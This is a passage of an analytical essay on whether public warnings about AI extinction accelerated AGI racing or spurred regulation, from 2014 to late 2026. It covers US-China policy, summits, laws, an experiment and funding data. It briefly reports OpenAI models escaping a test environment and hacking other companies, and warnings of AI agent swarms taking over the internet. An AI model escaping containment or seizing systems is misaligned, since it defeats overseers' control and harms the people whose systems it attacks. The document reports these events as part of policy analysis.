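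A warning that AI could kill everyone therefore gives this official a reason to hold back only if holding back would make the disaster less likely. The most obvious way it could do so is by persuading the rival to hold back too, but the example assumes the rival will go ahead regardless. Much of the argument about AI and China is about whether that assumption is true.

### Talk of a race and an actual race

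Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the rhetoric of a race from a real one. Talk of a race can lead people to cut corners on safety even if no rival is competing, and enough of it can start a real race, which also makes conflict more likely. When they wrote the paper in November 2017, they already saw some real competition. Companies were competing for a small number of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

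Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since applied this distinction to the United States and China. In a 2025 paper he called the idea that they are racing for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because it misdescribes what China is doing and could become true if enough people act on it. In 2026 he and three co-authors traced how technology companies have used the idea. One of the co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws on their paper.

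The distinction also affects what counts as evidence about warnings. A president who talks about winning has adopted the rhetoric, but showing that a warning sped up AGI would require evidence of money or chips that the government would not otherwise have provided, or rules it would not otherwise have repealed.

### Rivalry before ChatGPT

American fear of losing to China in AI dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. AlphaGo's victories at Go probably did more than any warning about AI to prompt China's ambitions, since the investor Kai-Fu Lee later described them as the country's "Sputnik moment". In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

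Altman was using the same fear that year. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The government didn't provide the money, and one official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". This suggests that warnings can lead to racing indirectly. The warnings of 2014 and 2015 probably brought OpenAI's founding forward, and its co-founder then told officials that America was in a race.

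The most consequential American measure came before ChatGPT. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the United States no longer wanted just a relative advantage over rivals but "as large of a lead as possible", according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The pause letter and the extinction statement were published the following year, so they can't have caused any of this.

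Older warnings might have contributed to the controls by influencing the people who shaped them. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the controls partly to Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Matheny had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Open Philanthropy helped fund CSET and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

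This is the narrow form of the awareness mechanism, applied to officials instead of founders. But Matheny's background doesn't show that fear of extinction persuaded anyone else to approve the controls. The administration said it was acting because of China's military and surveillance, which would have worried any American government. The controls directly slowed Chinese AI and did not speed up American AI, though they could still have made a race more likely by convincing Chinese leaders that China needed its own chips.

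### The documents of 2024 to 2026

After ChatGPT's release, proposals for national AI strategies became more explicit about AGI. The table lists the main proposals and the role the AI risk literature seems to have played in each.

| Date | Document or remark | Aim | Role of the risk literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | Get to superintelligence before China | Source |
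| October 2024 | US national security memorandum on AI | Use the best AI for defence and test it for dangers | Probable influence |
| November 2024 | US-China Commission's recommendation | Race to AGI with a "Manhattan Project-like" programme | None cited |
| March 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Deter any country from seizing a decisive lead | Source |
| May 2025 | Vance's remarks on *AI 2027* | No new policy | He had read it |
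| July 2025 | *America's AI Action Plan* | Global dominance through fewer rules and more data centres | Little or none |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission order | Use AI to speed up scientific research | None |
| September 2026 | Order on "super intelligence" | Rename AI in government documents | Vocabulary at most |

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* borrowed a good deal from people who warn about AI. He had worked on the OpenAI team that was looking for ways to control superhuman AI, and he considered the problem unsolved. He quoted I. J. Good on the ultraintelligent machine and credited the "doomers" with foresight, but he thought calls for a pause were naive. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and predicted that the US government would eventually run an AGI project. The essay also promoted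 the investment fund he was launching.

"Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, is the clearest example of an author turning ideas about catastrophic risk into an argument for racing to build AGI. Its effect on officials is harder to establish. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024, which suggests that it reached people close to the next president, but she held no office.

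In the October 2024 memorandum, which uses the term "frontier AI" rather than AGI, President Biden told agencies to adopt such systems faster. He also ordered tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or carry out malicious acts on their own. Researchers who worry about catastrophe had been calling for tests like these, so they probably influenced the memorandum. It was also meant to keep the United States ahead of China.

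Buchanan, by then Biden's special adviser on AI, said in a December 2024 interview published by The Cipher Brief that the administration's AI policies had been consistent. He noted that it had been thinking about AI before ChatGPT and mentioned the chip controls. He had an interest in making the policy look coherent, but the dates support him. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Sullivan told Axios that the next few years would determine both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. He had plainly absorbed the warnings, but he had wanted the largest possible American lead since 2022.

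The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most direct call for a race. In November 2024 it recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The Commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task, and asked for AI companies to get long-term government contracts and priority access to supplies. The recommendation does not cite any warnings or mention losing control of AI.

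Aschenbrenner's essay, published five months earlier, may have influenced the Commission, since he also drew on the Manhattan Project. But Altman had been using the comparison since 2015, and one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI to the military. The Commission could therefore have made its recommendation without any influence from *Superintelligence*.

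In March 2025, three authors with different histories argued against such a programme. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Eric Schmidt had invested in Anthropic and chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for much higher military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement six weeks earlier telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

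Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that China would sabotage an American AGI project for fear of either American dominance or an AI that nobody could control. It would start with cyberattacks and might later strike data centres. The authors think the threat of sabotage could deter every major power from a bid for superintelligence. They also want to keep advanced chips from terrorists and hostile states, and to make chips in the United States. The risk literature thus led the authors to oppose a race to superintelligence, but they still encourage competition in chips and military AI. The US government has not visibly adopted their plan for deterrence.

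### Vance, the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read one of the prominent warnings. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Lawfare reports the same worry in its account of the administration's turn against regulation.

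Vance's answer resembles the reasoning of the characters in *AI 2027*. In a passage quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, they believe they must keep developing more capable AI "or they will catastrophically lose to China". *AI 2027* was meant to describe how this reasoning leads to disaster. If Vance had taken it as advice, that would be a clear example of the awareness mechanism.

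But he held similar views before the scenario came out. Two months earlier, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that too much regulation could kill the industry and warned about authoritarian regimes using AI (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). *AI 2027* doesn't seem to have given him the idea of a race, and it may have made him a little more uneasy about it.

The US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It defines winning as having the largest AI ecosystem and setting the world's standards. That month the administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China, which upset many national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

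The H20 decision is hard to explain if the administration believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world. Some of its members openly rejected that belief. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led AI policy at the time, said America would win if the world ran on American technology. They wanted to win a contest for customers, a goal that doesn't depend on fear of extinction.

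In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data to AI systems that could test hypotheses and automate research. His order compares this project, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, so people sometimes mistake it for the AGI project that the Commission wanted. The order covers subjects such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials, and says that America is in a race for technological dominance. It does not set AGI as a goal or mention the risk of extinction. The mission could still speed up AGI somewhat if better scientific AI helps with AI research.

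### DeepSeek and the companies

DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump had promised the repeal during the campaign, so the model can't have been the reason for it, though Sacks said it showed that Trump "was right to rescind" the order. DeepSeek probably mattered more for what followed, since it gave opponents of regulation a concrete Chinese rival to point to. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

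Companies had been using China as an argument for much longer. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that industry has used the idea of an AI arms race to resist regulation since the mid-2010s. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on what became the Action Plan, and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

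Marc Andreessen rejects warnings of AI catastrophe, yet he calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". His position is especially strong evidence that talk of an AI race doesn't depend on those warnings.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organizations use both talk of an alleged arms race and warnings about speculative existential risks to justify adopting military AI quickly. They say this sacrifices the strict safety standards that engineers developed for nuclear power and weapons. They may be right that the military is accepting unreliable systems. But they don't separate the effects of the two justifications, so their argument can't establish whether officials would have been more careful if they had heard only about an arms race with China.

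Much of this history relies on an article in Transformer that has a conflict of interest. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which the article describes as part of the network that influenced the Biden administration. The article discloses the funding and still criticises the network.

### Warnings that ask for restraint and warnings that ask for victory

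People who warn about AI ask governments for very different things. The signatories of the pause letter wanted everyone to stop for six months, Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide shutdown, and Aschenbrenner wanted America to win the AI race. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals, but in September 2026 he called for a joint slowdown.

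The Biden administration wanted both testing and a large lead over China, a position close to the one Amodei took in 2024. But it had imposed the chip controls two years before his essay, so the essay can't have been the source. More generally, officials seem to have taken up the warnings that suited policies they already had.

In September 2026, the Trump administration faced an unusually clear test of how it responds to calls for restraint. On 12 September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked for outside scrutiny, common safety standards among democracies, and negotiations with China. Altman and Hassabis supported him, and Musk and Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

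Trump refused and called the concerns "a hoax". He said that robots would not take over the world, and told reporters that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. Sacks, who had left his White House role, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals.

The warning seems not to have changed the president's position. He had been promising American dominance in AI since January 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was telling him that the risks were overblown. His response only superficially fits the awareness mechanism, in that company heads said AI was about to become enormously powerful, and he accepted that claim but dismissed the danger.

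On 29 September Trump met technology leaders at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The new name does not itself add any investment. Bostrom's book made the word famous as the name of a danger, but Trump more likely got it from the industry, since Meta, for example, had named its main AI lab after superintelligence in 2025.

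The administration has been more willing to act on specific dangers. In June 2026 it blocked two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity protections. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that an order that month asked companies to let the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release, though they could decline. Officials seem to have responded more to what existing models could do than to forecasts of losing control.

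### How Chinese officials read the talk of AGI

If the United States races to build AGI because it expects China to, it matters whether Chinese leaders want AGI. Their published plans show less interest in it than many Americans assume. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's broadest national AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its main purpose is to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

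Part of the difference is linguistic. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds like a tool with many uses rather than a machine that surpasses humanity. This makes one earlier statement hard to interpret. In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks. The leaders could have been responding to the letter, but they could also have been responding to ChatGPT, which was five months old and which Chinese companies were hurrying to copy.

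China also doesn't appear to be spending like a state racing to AGI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which an American-style AGI programme would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but with much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". There could still be a secret programme, which published plans would not reveal.

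There is much less evidence of how Chinese officials read Western warnings. Some eminent Chinese scientists share the concern, though that doesn't show what anyone in the Politburo thinks. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, wrote a 2024 paper on extreme AI risks with Bengio and Hinton.

The best anecdote is about American talk of an AI race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that its opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark is weak evidence, but it shows how talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. Nobody seems to have documented a Chinese official who read an extinction warning and concluded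 that China should build AGI first.

Some analysts also doubt that the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a commentary arguing that Chinese labs would probably follow American ones closely, just as other countries soon built the atomic bomb. If officials believed this, they would have much less reason to try to build AGI first, even if they still thought superintelligence would be very powerful.

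### An experiment on racing

Officials may respond more to what a rival does than to how dangerous AI is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested this idea with 338 participants recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Once five rounds had been played, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

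Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even when always playing Unsafe carried a 90% chance of losing everything, the best choice depended on the rival. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a player who did the same would tie and earn 59 points. Always playing Unsafe would win the race but earn only about 12 points on average. Against a rival who always played Unsafe, always playing Safe would earn 5.4 points and always playing Unsafe about 6.8. A single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe, at a 10% risk, so the game rewarded small shortcuts.

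The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses for the experiment: that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that each person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. They found no significant evidence for either.

The result in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. The most reliable predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's last move. When two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The effect of position was less clear. After both had played Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis ignored players' first moves (p = 0.113). After a participant had played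 Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with those further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again. The phrase "falling behind" therefore somewhat overstates the findings.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these associations don't show that one move caused the next. Every participant also faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have behaved without competition. The Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to stop racing, funded Han's work, but the abstract prominently reports the failed predictions.

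The results apply only loosely to governments. A head of state has advisers, voters, spies and months to think, and can negotiate a treaty and check whether the other side is keeping it. Participants always knew the score, whereas nobody knows exactly how far China is behind. The biggest difference is who bears the risk. In the experiment, a player who lost the race was safe from setbacks, but an AI that escapes human control may also destroy the country that came second. That gives both governments a better reason to cooperate than the participants had, but dropping out of the race offers no protection.

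No participant read a warning about AI, so the experiment doesn't test the awareness mechanism directly. In the closest comparison, the group with a maximum risk of 90% played about as safely as the group with a maximum risk of 60%. If officials behave similarly, news that a rival has caught up, as with DeepSeek-R1, would speed up AGI more than a statement about extinction. Warnings would be most likely to cause racing if, like *Situational Awareness*, they also told officials that a rival was about to start.

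## Regulation and restraint that followed the same warnings

Suppose a warning persuades one investor to put $1 billion into an AGI lab and one government to start testing new models before their release. Someone who counts only the investment will conclude that the warning backfired, and someone who counts only the tests will conclude that it worked. The net effect depends on both:

net effect = speed-up − slowing − added safety effort

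Each term includes only what the warning caused. For someone who thinks AGI is dangerous, a positive result means the warning did more harm than good.

Speed-up, slowing and safety effort cannot be added up directly because they have no common unit. The first two can be measured in months, at least in principle, but safety effort is measured in researchers, tests and pounds. The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. A month's delay just before AGI arrives, when researchers can study systems very like it, is probably more useful than a month's delay in 2015.

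To add up the terms, we would have to convert them to a common unit, such as the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month sooner AGI arrives adds 0.05 percentage points to that probability. If warnings speed up AGI by six months and delay it by one, it arrives five months sooner, which adds 0.25 points. If the warnings also lead governments to spend £300 million on safety, and each £100 million removes 0.1 points, the total is 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the warnings helped slightly. If each £100 million removes only 0.02 points, the total is 0.25 − 0.06 = +0.19, so they did harm. Two people could therefore agree on how the warnings affected AGI's timing and safety spending but disagree on whether they backfired.

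### Bills and debates in 2023

Policymakers paid far more attention to AI in 2023 than in 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in each year and also give counts of bills:

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 88 | 181 |
| AI bills proposed in state legislatures | About 35 | 191 |
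| Local officials who want government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republican local officials who want this | 43% | 68% |
| Local officials who expect AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The pause letter and the extinction statement came out in 2023, but the timing of these bills doesn't show that the warnings produced regulation, because ChatGPT is a confounder here, as it is for that year's funding boom. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts attribute the surge in regulation to ChatGPT, though they can't rule out other influences.

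The content of the new laws also suggests that legislators were responding to ordinary AI products. Fourteen of the state bills became law that year, and many of the new laws dealt with police use of AI, profiling, deepfakes in political advertising and similar issues, which legislators could worry about without having heard of superintelligence.

The survey data could provide a better test. Officials answered the second survey in May and June 2023, and the extinction statement came out on 30 May, so a researcher could compare answers from before and after that date. If half the officials answered before the statement and half after, the comparison would reliably detect a change of about 11 percentage points in support for regulation.

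On 9 May 2023, just after Hinton's resignation became public, a member of Britain's House of Lords asked what the government made of his concerns (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The minister described a white paper that the government had already published in March and did not announce any new policy in response to the warning.

The Conservative MP Matt Warman opened a general debate on AI on 29 June by saying it was extraordinary that there had never been one before (House of Commons, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The peer who proposed a Lords debate in July gave the progress of large language models as his first reason and added that questions of existential risk had "resurfaced" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Like Altman in 2015, he probably couldn't have said how much each had influenced him.

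### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

The strongest evidence that a warning led to policy comes from Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given on 26 October, he quoted the extinction statement and said that when so many of AI's biggest developers "themselves warn of these risks", leaders have a responsibility to act. He then announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models, and mentioned an international summit at Bletchley Park the following week.

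When the statement came out, Sunak shared it online and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. About a week later, Sanchez Graells wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. Sunak announced plans for the summit in June, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

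But Sunak was already working on AI before the extinction statement. On 18 May he promised "guardrails", and *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (LBC, 2023), which reports the promise, mentions ChatGPT, jobs and disinformation. On 24 May he discussed safety with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (*PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) connects that meeting to ChatGPT's release. The extinction statement came too late to have caused either event, but the pause letter and Hinton's resignation could have contributed.

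Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, explained it differently. In evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he said that extraordinary investment in AI had made the public and policymakers interested. In his account, investment led to political attention, the reverse of the awareness mechanism. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, and said nobody could predict what they would be able to do. He mentioned neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement in his explanation.

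Sunak in his speech and Altman in his May 2015 email both gave their reasons at the time, and both were trying to persuade an audience. Politicians also have more reason than investors to mention a warning in public, because quoting hundreds of experts makes a prime minister look responsible, while talking about extinction may alarm a fund manager's clients. The public record therefore probably exaggerates the role of warnings in regulation compared with their role in investment.

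The extinction statement probably didn't start Sunak's interest in AI, but it may well have helped turn that interest towards catastrophic risk. When his government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, one aim was to help Britain build and adopt its own AI. By October, Sunak was describing the same money as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided.

The summit achieved more than Clifford had expected in the summer. All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks. They agreed to produce a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair. Nine companies also agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release.

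These measures added safety effort but did little to slow AI down. Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee not to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. Testing can delay a release, as Clifford noted of OpenAI's six months of testing GPT-4, but a lab can continue its research while it waits.

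Sunak also used the speech to promote AI. He mentioned almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and argued that leading the world in safe AI would attract jobs and investment to Britain. The government had announced the supercomputer money before the pause letter, so it doesn't count as a speed-up caused by the 2023 warnings. But if the institute did attract AI companies to Britain, it would belong in two terms of the net-effect formula.

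### Biden's order and the state laws

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* describes the order as sprawling and specific about only a few issues, including biological weapons. The order set a lower computing-power threshold for reporting models trained mainly on biological data than for reporting other models. People who warned about catastrophe had been calling for such rules, but an ordinary national security official could also have wanted them.

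Biden seems to have had several sources of concern. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said the president had found plenty more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Biden's executive order mostly required companies to test and report, not to slow down, and Trump revoked it less than 15 months later.

State legislation is more closely tied to the people who issue warnings. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes as aimed largely at existential risks. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The same people wanted both the statement and the bill, and would probably have lobbied for a bill without the statement, so the sponsorship does not show that one caused the other. If the statement contributed,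 it would have been by making legislators more willing to listen.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements, and neither law requires companies to stop training a model. SB 53 covers the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, an idea that comes more from the literature on AI risk than from experience with ChatGPT. This suggests that decades of warnings influenced the law, but doesn't show that any particular letter did.

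Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute more than $600 million in 2021, before the institute published its pause letter, so the letter can't have attracted the donation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites the money as a sign of rising concern, but wrongly dates it to 2024.

### What the pause letter achieved

Six months after the pause letter, no lab had paused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (September 2023) nevertheless suggests that the letter's organisers might be succeeding in the longer term. It credits them with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI. It also reports that, after the letter, voters told pollsters they were worried, the White House obtained safety commitments from companies, and regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their rules.

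Axios attributes only the first of these directly to the letter. The others came after the letter, but also after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nearly two years before the letter, so at most the letter affected how quickly the European Union finished the act and how strict it was.

Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, told Axios that the White House commitments were "not nearly up to the task". He had more hope for the British summit and for American legislation, which he expected in 2024 but Congress did not pass. He pointed to China, where companies need approval before releasing chatbots, as proof that governments can slow AI if they want to.

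Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, thought the letter had done damage because the people who wrote it had lost credibility with AI developers by implying that only they cared about humanity. His company was competing in the race they wanted to stop, but his objection suggests another possible harm, which is that a warning that annoys developers could reduce safety effort even if it attracts no investors.

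That year, some people who feared AI worried instead that the warnings had succeeded too soon. One researcher thought AGI was probably more than ten years away. If so, people in 2028 would remember that experts had predicted extinction and nothing had happened. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, and the public would be hardest to persuade just as the danger became real.

Others replied that AI would keep advancing visibly, so nobody would think the experts had cried wolf. But a decade of useful and apparently harmless products could make people more sceptical of the danger, even if it also convinced them that AI was powerful. Events so far mostly support the reply. By 2026 AI was improving quickly and had caused some alarming incidents, and more people inside the labs were issuing warnings. Trump still called the danger a hoax, but he gave no sign that failed predictions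 from 2023 were the reason.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. An early version of the page lists 1,171 names, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324.

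The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. News reports often describe the letter more broadly, as a call for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". Some wanted more than the letter requested, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who added that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

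The letter followed a series of frightening results, just as the pause letter had followed GPT-4. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several. In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a way to coordinate a global pause. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies.

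The clearest cases of slowing came before the letter, so it can't have caused them. OpenAI paused its training after the breach, according to Altman, and the US government had already held up releases by both OpenAI and Anthropic because of what the models could do. Older warnings might have contributed, because people who had spent years hearing about loss of control may have taken the breach more seriously than an ordinary hack.

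Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped write the letter and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with the White House. These discussions did not lead to an agreed slowdown, and Trump rejected one in September. Senator Bernie Sanders, however, proposed a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He argued that letting companies continue would be irresponsible if their own leaders admitted they were losing control.

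Sanders's statement is good evidence that warnings from insiders can prompt a proposal for restraint, though he already distrusted large technology companies. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page for another bill, cites both the employees' letter and the OpenAI breach. Representative Ted Lieu argued for a kill switch mainly by comparing AI with cars, food and other products that regulators can recall. He also said brakes let cars go fast, so he didn't see restraint and progress as opposites.

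### Investment after the employees' letter

If warnings advertise AGI, this one should have been unusually effective. The people building the technology said publicly that it might soon improve itself.

AI companies raised $102 billion of the $159 billion in venture funding worldwide between July and September 2026, according to Crunchbase data in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Total funding fell 25% from about $212 billion the previous quarter, which included Anthropic's $65 billion round. Without that round, funding rose 8%, from about $147 billion to $159 billion, so the fall may not count against the awareness mechanism.

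That increase means little because it is about as large as the difference between this count and one by the accounting firm KPMG, which put the same quarter's funding at $170.9 billion (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026).

The number of very large funding rounds fits the mechanism better. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, up from 16 in the previous quarter, and Safe Superintelligence's $5 billion round was one of the two largest. However, the quarter began four weeks before the letter, and deals of that size can take months. Investors were also already spending heavily, as Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, reported record venture funding for the six months before the quarter began.

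The totals therefore show no clear rise or fall in response to the letter. Dates for the 27 large rounds would help, especially the dates when investors agreed to the terms.

### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, UK prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves good purposes. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" along these lines. The government also cited £500 million of new funding for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting public services, only some of which is safety effort in the sense used here.

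Burnham told MPs that the idea came from talks with AI companies and other leaders, and from the AI Security Institute, as Sunak's institute is now called, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute had written to him the day before that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also mentioned a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, so events also influenced his decision.

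Burnham credited Sunak with establishing the institute, and Sunak had cited the extinction statement when he announced it. A one-sentence warning in 2023 therefore plausibly led to a prime minister's call for restraint three years later. This chain of influence has the same weakness as the one from *Superintelligence* to OpenAI to ChatGPT, since Britain might have set up a similar body after ChatGPT anyway. But if the early warnings are to blame for what OpenAI did later, the extinction statement also deserves some credit for what the institute did later.

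Investors' response to Burnham is still unknown. In January, data firms will publish deal totals for the last quarter of 2026, but the quarter was two-thirds over when Burnham spoke, so most of the deals counted will predate the call.
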